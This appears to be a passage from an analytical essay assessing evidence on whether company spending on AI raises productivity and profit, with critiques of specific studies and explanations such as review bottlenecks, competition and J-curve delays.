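If AI hiring followed a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above the average would be ahead of about 84% of the others. Hiring is probably more lopsided, with a few companies hiring many specialists and most hiring hardly any. The result therefore compares heavy investors with the rest, and doesn't mean that AI raised productivity by 6.2% at a typical company.

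It is unusual for the gain in total factor productivity to be the larger of the two. The standard formula is

growth in output per worker = growth in total factor productivity + capital's share × growth in capital per worker

If capital's share of income is one third, the two gains are consistent only if capital per worker grew about 4 points less over the six years at the companies hiring AI staff. That gap may be noise, but nothing in the figures suggests that extra equipment produced the gain. The finance chiefs Baslandze and colleagues surveyed also reported gains that came mostly from total factor productivity.

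Babina, He and Jiang trace the gains to organisation capital, which they measure from the descriptions of workers' jobs. An employee who builds a system that records how the company prices unusual orders adds to this capital, because everyone can still use that knowledge after the employee has left, whereas using a chatbot to draft one quotation faster adds nothing lasting. By this measure, 58% of AI jobs build organisation capital, against 31% of other jobs. The share among AI jobs rose from about half in 2010 to nearly two thirds in 2024, while the share among other jobs stayed at around a third.

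The productivity gains came from AI jobs of this kind. According to a summary by Babina, the gains took several years to build up and were largest at companies that started with little organisation capital.

A rise in sales per worker is a return only if it earns the company more than it cost to achieve. At $390,000 of sales per employee, the median in the finance chiefs' survey, a 6.2% rise comes to about $24 million a year for a company of 1,000 people. If the company keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar after materials and other costs, it has about $7.3 million, enough to employ 29 specialists at $250,000 each. A company that needed 50 specialists to get the same gain would lose money.

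### Whether better companies simply hire more AI staff

Companies choose whether to invest in AI, and the ones that do may be better run, richer or faster-growing to begin with. This selection problem affects every comparison of company accounts. A well-run company might hire AI specialists and also raise its productivity for other reasons.

Babina, He and Jiang tested several other explanations, and Long reports that none accounts for the result. They checked acquisitions and offshoring, because a company can raise its sales per worker by buying a more productive rival or moving low-paid jobs abroad. They also checked whether the AI investors had already been pulling ahead, and whether the pandemic or a boom in particular industries had favoured them.

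Another finding is probably stronger evidence that AI hiring is more than a mark of good management. In the previous decade, AI investment did not go with faster productivity growth, as it should have if good management were the only explanation. The kind of AI jobs a company added also matters, and a general difference between good and bad companies wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

None of this rules out the possibility that another change, made at the same time as the AI hiring, raised productivity. If a new chief executive took over in 2019, hired 30 AI specialists and closed two weak divisions, productivity would rise after the hiring with no unusual trend beforehand, but the closures might be the main cause. The 2026 paper therefore describes its main result as an association.

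*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper, dealt with this problem better. It identified AI staff from résumés and used the supply of AI graduates from universities as what economists call an instrument. Some companies had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research, so when demand for AI skills took off, they found it easier to hire AI staff, for reasons that had little to do with how well they were run. If those companies also grew faster, AI hiring is the likelier cause. The paper found that AI investment raised companies' growth, mainly through new products. That makes a causal reading of the newer result more plausible, but it is evidence about growth in an earlier period, not about productivity since 2018.

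### Companies that told investors about AI

Large companies hold quarterly calls with investors, in which managers often describe what they are doing with AI. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (2026), Rice, of the Central Bank of Ireland, and Guerrini, of the European Central Bank, used a language model to search 340,361 of these calls for statements that a company was using or investing in AI. On 500 sentences that people had also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs 87.2% of the time. The researchers then linked the calls to quarterly accounts for 13,331 listed companies worldwide from 2010 to the end of 2025.

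The researchers counted a company as an adopter once it had reported AI use for two consecutive quarters. Adopters were larger and growing faster than other companies before they adopted AI, so the researchers matched 1,296 of them with companies in the same sector that never adopted it and had similar size, profit margins and past growth.

The table shows how much faster or slower adopters grew than their matches after adopting, in percentage points a year. The intervals come from the published standard errors.

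| Growth in | Quarters before ChatGPT's release | Quarters since |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | −0.3 (−1.2 to 0.5) | −0.7 (−1.3 to −0.1) |
| Revenue | −1.8 (−3.1 to −0.4) | +0.7 (−0.9 to 2.4) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 (−2.7 to −0.2) | +1.6 (−0.1 to 3.3) |

Rice and Guerrini interpret the change as an early dip followed by the first signs of a gain. The gain is still uncertain because its interval includes zero, though barely. About half of the gain reflects slower hiring.

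Before ChatGPT, companies that talked about AI did worse than the companies they were matched with. Babina, He and Jiang, by contrast, found gains from 2018. But the two studies count different companies as AI investors. One follows listed companies around the world from the quarter they began reporting AI use, and the other follows American companies' staff over six years. Babina's review would lead one to expect this kind of disagreement.

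Torsten Slok claims that AI has had no financial payoff for companies outside the technology industry. When Rice and Guerrini left out American technology companies, revenue per employee after adoption grew 0.15 points a year faster at adopters than at the matched companies, a difference indistinguishable from zero. That figure covers the whole period, including the dip before ChatGPT, so it is about as consistent with Slok's claim as with a small recent gain. Profit margins at all adopters rose by about 2 points after ChatGPT, but their margins had already begun to diverge from those of the matched companies before adoption.

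Rice and Guerrini warn that talking about AI isn't the same as using it, and that matching can't remove differences they couldn't observe, such as a restructuring planned for the same year.

### A study that found banks losing money

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports a much worse result for American banks: adopting generative AI cut their return on equity, which is profit as a share of shareholders' capital, by 4.28 percentage points. The average return in the data was 10.8%, so this would be a loss of about 40% of profit.

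The paper describes a dataset of 809 financial institutions, but only 126 had complete data, and the headline result compares just ten adopters with 36 banks that never adopted AI. Kikuchi weighted the 36 so that their combined profits followed the same path as the adopters' before 2023, then attributed any later difference to AI. This method, called synthetic difference-in-differences, is sound when the groups are reasonably large and nothing else sets them apart after the starting date.

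Kikuchi inferred which banks had adopted generative AI from keywords in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A single mention was enough, and the list included "digital transformation", "algorithmic trading" and "machine learning application" as well as "ChatGPT". A bank that had traded by algorithm for ten years could therefore count as a new user of generative AI in 2023, while one that gave all its staff a chatbot but used none of the keywords in its filings would count as a non-user.

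The timing is just as bad, because the treatment period starts in the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and depositors were pulling money out of other regional banks. Interest rates had risen very fast over the previous year, and banks that held many long-term bonds, or whose depositors were quick to leave, suffered far more than others. Weighting banks by their profits from 2018 to 2022 can't remove this difference, because rates were mostly low in those years and profits would hardly have shown which banks were vulnerable. With only ten adopters, two or three badly hit banks could produce much of the result.

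The size of the loss is hard to believe too. Kikuchi also found that adoption cut profit by 0.456% of assets, or $26.5 million a year for the median bank in the data, which has $5.8 billion of assets. At the $2,068 per employee that American firms expected to spend on AI in 2026, that would pay for AI for about 12,800 people. A bank of that size probably employs fewer than a thousand. Kikuchi attributes the losses to spending on chips, data scientists and consultants, but the data don't include what the banks spent on AI.

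The paper's quarterly results don't fit its conclusion either. The adopters' return on equity had already fallen 3.1 points behind that of the comparison banks in the quarter before they first mentioned AI, and the gap narrowed by 1.9 points when they did. Their return on assets rose from slightly below the comparison group's to above it. If AI costs caused the decline, it should have come after adoption. Kikuchi argues that the banks were already investing in preparation, but if the method worked, the quarters before adoption should have shown no difference between the groups.

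In a second model in the paper, AI adopters earn 0.42 points more on equity, the opposite of the first result. Kikuchi attributes this to stronger banks adopting AI first. The second model isn't reliable either, because the paper reports 24,270 observations for it although the dataset has profit figures for only 13,777. The study is too weak to count as evidence that AI either hurts or helps banks.

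### Ramp's heaviest spenders doubled their revenue

Payment records avoid the keyword problem because they show which companies paid for AI. Ramp reported in the spring that the quarter of its customers spending the most on AI had more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, while revenue at customers that spent nothing on AI grew 15%. That is at least 25% a year for the top spenders and less than 5% for those that spent nothing.

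Ramp adds that the two groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but it doesn't explain how it chose the groups or measured revenue. Similar growth before then also does little to rule out the possibility that later growth led to the AI spending. A startup might have grown slowly until 2023, found a popular product, raised money and then spent heavily on AI tools. Its growth before ChatGPT would look ordinary, and its later growth would have come before the spending.

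Higher revenue can also cause higher AI spending. A company that builds a model into its product can become one of the heaviest spenders because its sales grew.

Selection alone could produce a gap as wide as Ramp's. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies of equal size, AI has no effect on revenue. Twenty-five are young companies that triple their revenue, and 75 are ordinary ones that grow 15%. If 15 of the 25 heaviest AI spenders are young companies, the heavy spenders' revenue grows by 126% on average ((15 × 200% + 10 × 15%) / 25). If the companies that buy no AI are all ordinary ones, their revenue grows by 15%.

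Ramp customers that buy AI differ from those that don't. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Ramp economists Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked payments to staff records for 21,559 Ramp customers. They counted a company as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. In the year before adoption, the median adopter's headcount grew by 6.0%, compared with 1.6% at companies that never adopted. Venture capital had backed 34% of adopters and 9.5% of the others.

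Because of this, Kharazian and colleagues mainly compared adopters with companies that hadn't yet adopted AI but later would, rather than with companies that never did, which is the kind of comparison Ramp's revenue figures rely on. The third of adopters that spent the most per employee increased their headcount by about 10% over two years relative to similar later adopters. Lighter spenders showed no clear change.

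This is a fairer test, but it measures staffing, not revenue or profit. The heavy spenders had also already diverged from the later adopters in three of the 11 months checked before adoption. A funding round could explain both the AI purchases and the hiring. The heavy spenders averaged $33.67 per employee a month, a tiny fraction of what Ramp's top 1% paid in October 2026.

### Diminishing returns, tested on invented companies

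Even if the early, heavy investors did gain from AI, the next dollar they spend may bring less, and so may the first dollar spent by companies that start later. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, October 2026) proposes a way to measure this and tests it on simulated data. Agyekum generated 20,000 artificial companies with the structure of Canadian business records and built diminishing returns into them to see whether the statistical tests would find the pattern. The tests found it in 93% of simulations. Agyekum states that the results are not estimates of what AI did at real companies.

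Anyone who cites it as evidence that returns to AI diminish is therefore citing an assumption. The method could still be useful once Agyekum applies it to real Canadian data, because it deals with selection differently from the studies above. It scores each company by how much of the work in its 2019 to 2021 jobs a language model could do, rather than by whether the company chose AI. A company with 60% of its payroll in jobs scored 0.5 and 40% in jobs scored 0.1 would score 0.34. The company couldn't have chosen that mix of jobs in response to ChatGPT, which didn't exist yet.

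Suppose 20% of companies in one group use AI and average productivity across the whole group rises by 1.0%, which is a 5% gain for each user. In the next, more exposed group, 30% use AI and productivity rises by 1.3%. The extra 10% of companies added only 0.3 points, or 3% each. This comparison shows whether productivity gains are slowing because additional users benefit less or because the number of users is growing more slowly. The two causes can't be told apart from a simple curve of productivity against exposure.

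The simulations also showed a problem with a common check for selection, which tests whether companies were already on different paths. When economists group the data by only about 40 industries, the test often finds a difference that isn't there, so a study can fail the check even when its comparison is sound.

The better evidence of diminishing returns among real companies is still Jellyfish's data, which comes from software teams' records rather than company accounts. In that data, extra tokens brought fewer and fewer additional code changes.

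### What accounts can say about the agents of 2026

None of the company results above extends past February 2026. The hiring study ends in 2024, the studies of investor calls and of banks end in 2025, as do Ramp's revenue figures, and the headcount study ends just as spending on agents was starting to rise quickly. These results can show whether earlier investment in AI coincided with better results, but not whether the money that pushed companies over their 2026 budgets was well spent.

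The gap is wider for Babina, He and Jiang, because they measured investment in AI specialists, who built systems that companies kept. A company that buys coding agents for 2,000 ordinary programmers may not employ any extra AI specialists, in which case it would look no different in their data. Its agents could also build organisation capital, for example by writing down how an old program works, but nobody has yet measured how often they do.

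In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on American productivity growth so far. They attribute the recent pickup in growth to factors that predate generative AI. They also note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so a large gain at a few heavy users might not show up in the national figures.

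Newer accounts may not settle the matter either, because the effect at most companies is too small to detect. A company with $2 billion in revenue might have 500 developers who cost $16,000 a month each. If agents raised the developers' output by 24%, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated at Microsoft, the extra work would be worth about $23 million a year, or 1.15% of revenue. With Rice and Guerrini's 1,296 pairs of companies, growth in revenue per employee had to differ by about 1.7 percentage points a year to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so an investment that paid for itself several times over could go undetected.

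The heaviest spenders are an exception. At $10,200 per employee a month, a company with $390,000 of sales per employee would be spending 31% of its revenue on AI, and its accounts would soon show whether the spending paid off. But many of these companies are venture-backed startups that don't publish accounts, and some of the tokens they use go into products they sell.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found in work records from 718 firms that coding agents raised coding productivity, but software output rose less. Connecting that output to revenue is harder than measuring it.

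One way to test whether AI pays is to assign it at random to whole companies. Harvard's D^3, a research institute, has come close with a field experiment on 515 startups. But every startup got access to AI models, and only a random group got case studies on how to reorganise around them, so the experiment can test whether the case studies help but not whether AI pays. It is more practical to link token payments to companies' 2026 and 2027 accounts, and compare early buyers of agents with similar companies that bought them a few months later. Ramp already has the payment data and has used the same comparison to study headcount.

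## Why time saved does not always become profit

Even where AI clearly speeds up a task, the company that pays for it may not earn any more. A slower stage later in the process can hold up the extra work, and colleagues may spend hours checking it. Some of the saved time goes unused, and competition can force the company to pass the benefit on to customers. The company may also have to pay for reorganisation long before it gains anything.

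### Coding is only part of the work

Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed to deliver software, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Doubling the speed of coding (p = 0.3, s = 2) multiplies output by 1 / 0.85, a rise of about 18%. If coding took no time at all, output would be multiplied by 1 / 0.7, a rise of about 43%. For an engineer who costs $16,000 a month, an 18% gain is worth about $2,800, which is more than Uber's $1,500 limit. Even a 43% gain, worth about $6,900, is well below the $10,200 per employee that Ramp's top 1% typically spend.

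The formula also assumes that developers can spend the hours they save on the slower stages. If other people review the code and are already busy, faster coding only lengthens their queue.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the gain from AI coding tools remains at each stage from writing code to releasing it. The study covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matches each one who adopted an AI tool with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers who used both code completion and agents recorded 180% more commits, which are saved sets of code changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

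The researchers estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another, and 0.25 is low. If code and review matter equally, it gives

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × review^−3)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code without adding review raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by 26%. If the extra output from doubling then has to pass through another stage of the same kind, such as testing, the gain falls to about 9%. The GitHub data come mainly from public projects, so the loss inside companies may be larger or smaller.

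Company records show a similar pattern. In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton found that developers added 30% more lines of code after their companies adopted agents. The number of tasks they finished didn't rise significantly, and the data ruled out a rise of more than 12%. The tasks hadn't become bigger either, so larger tasks weren't hiding a gain. According to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), the November version has data up to August 2026 and shows a 44% rise in code and a 13.7% rise in finished tasks, a borderline result, while pull requests took 56% longer to get approval.

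The two versions cover different companies and months, so finished work may not really be catching up. If review stays at its current pace, the economists' model projects that software output will rise 58% by 2031 and then level off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, the projected rise is 341%.

If the bottleneck explanation is right, a company that removes the bottleneck should deliver more. The company that He and colleagues studied comes close to testing this. Automated reviewers took over much of its checking, and developers went on to merge about twice as many pull requests. But the company had worked around the bottleneck without removing it. Each change took longer to go from first commit to merge, and the queue for careful human review never returned to its earlier speed.

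### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Research outside software has the same problem. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), 637 American and British scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's interview *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). Codreanu said in the interview that discovery is still limited by tasks that AI may not yet do well. Laboratory work is one of them, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

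A laboratory that can test ten ideas a month will still test ten if AI raises the number of new ideas from 12 to 20. It gains only if it can pick better ideas from the longer list. That is somewhat doubtful, because scientists in the survey also reported a shift towards safer questions. A drug company in this position would have to pay for more laboratory capacity before the saved hours could bring in any money.

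Most of the survey team work for Google, which sells AI, and the seven hours are the scientists' own estimates. The growing backlog is more convincing, since a company selling AI has little reason to exaggerate it, but more than half of the scientists didn't report one.

### Checking and rework

AI can also create extra work for other people. Someone who uses it to write a program or report faster may hand colleagues more to read and correct, and that person's estimate of the time saved won't include the colleagues' hours.

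In Chen and Stratton's November estimates, agents cut coding labour by 22.7% and raised review labour by 43.4%. A developer who used to spend 30 hours a week coding and ten reviewing would save 6.8 hours of coding but spend 4.3 more hours on review. The net saving of 2.5 hours is little more than a third of the coding time saved. Hiring more reviewers is not an easy fix, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and Woodruff argues that a company can't buy that knowledge quickly.

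At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

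Automated reviewers alone may not help developers keep up with code reviews. Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Those who used AI for reviews found it no easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and the developers who were struggling most may have been the quickest to try AI review, which would hide a benefit. Respondents also complained that some colleagues didn't take responsibility for code that AI had written for them.

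LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports that 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code the same agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, paid for the survey.

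Evidence that AI-written code has more defects is weaker than the evidence that it takes longer to review. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, and reversals stayed flat at the company with the doubled output. But DORA linked AI adoption to less stable software as well as faster delivery, as Dubach notes in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. Some damage may appear only later, when someone has to change the code. The research cited by He and colleagues is mixed on this. An earlier study of open-source projects found that the Cursor editor increased speed briefly and code complexity for longer, while a controlled experiment found that developers had no more trouble maintaining code written with AI help.

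Scientists also check AI's work often. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed about a third of their requests by asking it to clarify, check or revise its answer, and did so more often when the request called for more expertise. Some of these follow-ups were probably ordinary refinement, which a human assistant's work would also need. But if they are mostly corrections, the people whose time costs most are doing much of the checking. All three researchers work for OpenAI, one as a contractor.

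Workers can also lose time repairing what colleagues built with AI. Scientific American describes engineers helping co-workers who had used AI to make incomplete software, and the main developers of open-source projects spending time on poor AI-written submissions. Neither example includes the number of hours lost.

If reviewers' hours fell along with coding hours and defects stayed flat, checking would no longer be a good explanation for the missing profit. The company with automated review may be heading that way. If its software remains stable for another year or two with less human attention, some of the old checking was probably unnecessary and companies can stop paying for it.

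### Minutes that never become money

Suppose each of 50 office workers saves 20 minutes a day. Together they save nearly 17 hours a day, about two full-time jobs, but all 50 jobs still exist. The employer gains if the team takes on more paid work, or if it doesn't replace the next two people who leave, which would save $10,000 a month if each costs $5,000 a month. Otherwise the payroll stays the same, the employer also pays for the AI, and r in the break-even formula is close to zero.

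A business that charges by the hour can lose revenue when AI speeds up its work. If a law firm bills $400 an hour and AI cuts a contract review from ten hours to six, the invoice falls from $4,000 to $2,400. To avoid the loss, the firm has to charge a fixed fee or find other paying work for the four hours saved.

The Danish records are the best evidence that time saved can go unused. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use showed no difference in employment, total wages or the kinds of people they hired, according to Imas. Those employers hadn't used the time saved to lower their payroll by the end of 2024, though they may have sold more.

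Coding agents haven't clearly changed payrolls either. Chen and Stratton found no effect on total employment and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and can't rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. Among listed companies, Rice and Guerrini found slower growth in staff numbers at AI adopters since ChatGPT's release, so some employers may be starting to turn the time saved into lower costs by hiring fewer people.

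If slack is the main problem, AI should add the most profit where there is always more paid work waiting. A support centre with a long queue can use every saved minute, while an accounts department that closes the books once a month gains little from finishing a day earlier. Slack can't explain a weak return on AI that sells directly to customers, as in the online retailer's experiments.

### When customers get the gain

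A company that cuts its costs before its rivals do can keep the savings as profit. Once they all have the same tools, some will lower their prices to win business, and the others have to follow. The table shows this for a made-up web design agency.

| Per website | Price | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Only this agency uses AI | $10,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
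| All agencies use AI | $8,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| All agencies use AI except this one | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 |

Once every agency uses AI, an executive could truthfully say in a survey that AI had done nothing for profit, even though cancelling it would cost the agency $2,000 per website. Comparing this year's accounts with last year's therefore misses the return, which would show up only in a comparison with agencies that don't use AI.

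Sales per employee, which many surveys use, may not show the gain either. If the agency's staff build 25% more websites and each sells for 20% less, sales stay the same (1.25 × 0.80 = 1).

Few studies have looked for this effect. The clearest evidence comes from books. New releases tripled between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, but it rose among the top 1,000 monthly releases in each category. According to Imas, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that readers' consumer surplus, the value they get beyond the price they pay, could eventually rise by 25% to 50%. There is no similar evidence for software yet. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the big app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps didn't rise, and a growing share of them reached almost nobody.

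Competition matters less for a company whose advantage rivals can't copy. Anyone can buy the same model, but the organisation capital that Babina, He and Jiang measured is harder to imitate. If companies in crowded markets kept higher profit margins for years after their rivals adopted the same tools, that would count against the competition explanation.

### Paying first, earning later

Accountants usually treat a new machine as an asset and spread its cost over several years, but when staff spend months redesigning how a department works, the company records their wages as a cost straight away. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe the result as a productivity J-curve, in which measured performance dips before it rises.

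The figures below are for an invented company that made a profit of $10 million before it started using AI.

| Year | Cost of reorganising | Gain from AI | Recorded profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.0 million | none | $7.0 million |
| 2 | $1.0 million | $1.5 million | $10.5 million |
| 3 | none | $3.0 million | $13.0 million |

The company is still $2.5 million behind after two years and is $0.5 million ahead only at the end of the third. Anyone who judged the project after the first year would call it a failure.

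Productivity statistics have the same flaw. They include the hours people spend building a new way of working but not the result, so measured productivity is too low at first. It is too high later, when the company benefits from know-how that nobody counted as an input. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that total factor productivity would be 15.9% higher than the official figure if statisticians included such investment related to software and computer hardware, according to Imas.

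McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that industrial AI reduced productivity and profit at American factories in the short run, and that gains came later. They used data they had collected with the Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021. Older businesses had the largest losses, perhaps because they had more old habits and equipment to change. Factories that used AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. A chatbot subscription requires far less change, so the early losses should be smaller and shorter.

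Computers are the usual precedent for AI. Companies invested heavily in them from the 1970s, but He and colleagues note that the investment paid off only when companies also reorganised their work, taught employees new skills and let more of them make decisions.

They see a similar delay in their own case. Output barely moved when the technology chief set the target, rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI, and took ten months to double. But output didn't dip at first, and time alone didn't bring the improvement. The average developer's gain was about as large three months after starting as at six or nine. Gains varied with how heavily developers used AI.

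Records of ChatGPT Enterprise customers show that their use was still growing fast in March 2026, which is also consistent with a period of learning. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that companies are still working out how to fit AI into their work. The growth in use is evidence that they are trying, but they may not succeed.

The computer precedent also offers only limited reassurance. People remember it because computers eventually paid off, but a technology that never pays off could look the same in its first years. The J-curve requires investment, and the median company in the finance chiefs' survey spent only $2,000 on AI in 2025. A company that bought a few AI licenses and changed nothing else can't expect a large delayed return, because it hasn't built anything that could produce one.

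### If the gains are simply small

Sceptics have a simpler explanation, that there is little profit to wait for. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that adopting AI doesn't guarantee higher productivity, because a company's structure, skills and incentives can cancel the benefit. Their model multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for how well the company's hierarchy supports its AI experts and one for how well its incentives encourage good use. A company that scored 0.7 on both would get about half of the value its AI experts could provide. The model isn't based on measurements, so it shows how gains could disappear but not how often they do.

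The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI may add much less to total factor productivity than people commonly assume. He adds up the savings task by task. If AI helps with tasks that make up 5% of a company's costs and makes them 25% cheaper, total costs fall by 1.25%. The weak point is the 5%, because agents have greatly widened the range of tasks that AI can do.

The gap between felt and measured speed in METR's first trial further supports the sceptical view, as do apps that almost nobody uses. But the view doesn't fit heavy users of coding agents well, since even the cautious estimates of their gains are mostly positive. It is more plausible for the typical company, which spends little on AI and has changed little about how it works.

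Delay and small gains look alike today. Data from 2027 onwards should separate them.

| Data to collect | If gains are delayed | If gains are small |
|---|---|---|
| Finance chiefs' figures for 2026 revenue | The gain implied by revenue rises from 0.6% towards the 1.8% they expected | The implied gain stays near 0.6% while reported gains keep rising |
| Accounts of companies that bought agents in early 2026, compared with similar later buyers | Early buyers do no better or worse at first, then pull ahead | No lasting difference appears |
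| Finished software per developer | It catches up with the growth in code as companies improve review | Code keeps growing and finished work doesn't |
| Spending on training and reorganisation | It falls after a few years and the gains continue | The gains disappear when the spending stops, or never appear |

If competition forces companies to pass their gains from AI on to customers as lower prices, their accounts will look as flat as those of companies that gained nothing. Researchers will therefore need data on prices and quantities as well as revenue, for example how many websites an agency builds and what it charges for each.

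They will also need a deadline, because people can excuse any disappointing result by saying the gains need more time. Companies that began spending heavily on agents in early 2026 will have three full years of accounts by early 2029. Buying a subscription takes far less time than rebuilding a factory, so if those companies have neither higher profits nor more output per worker by then, the gains are probably small rather than delayed.
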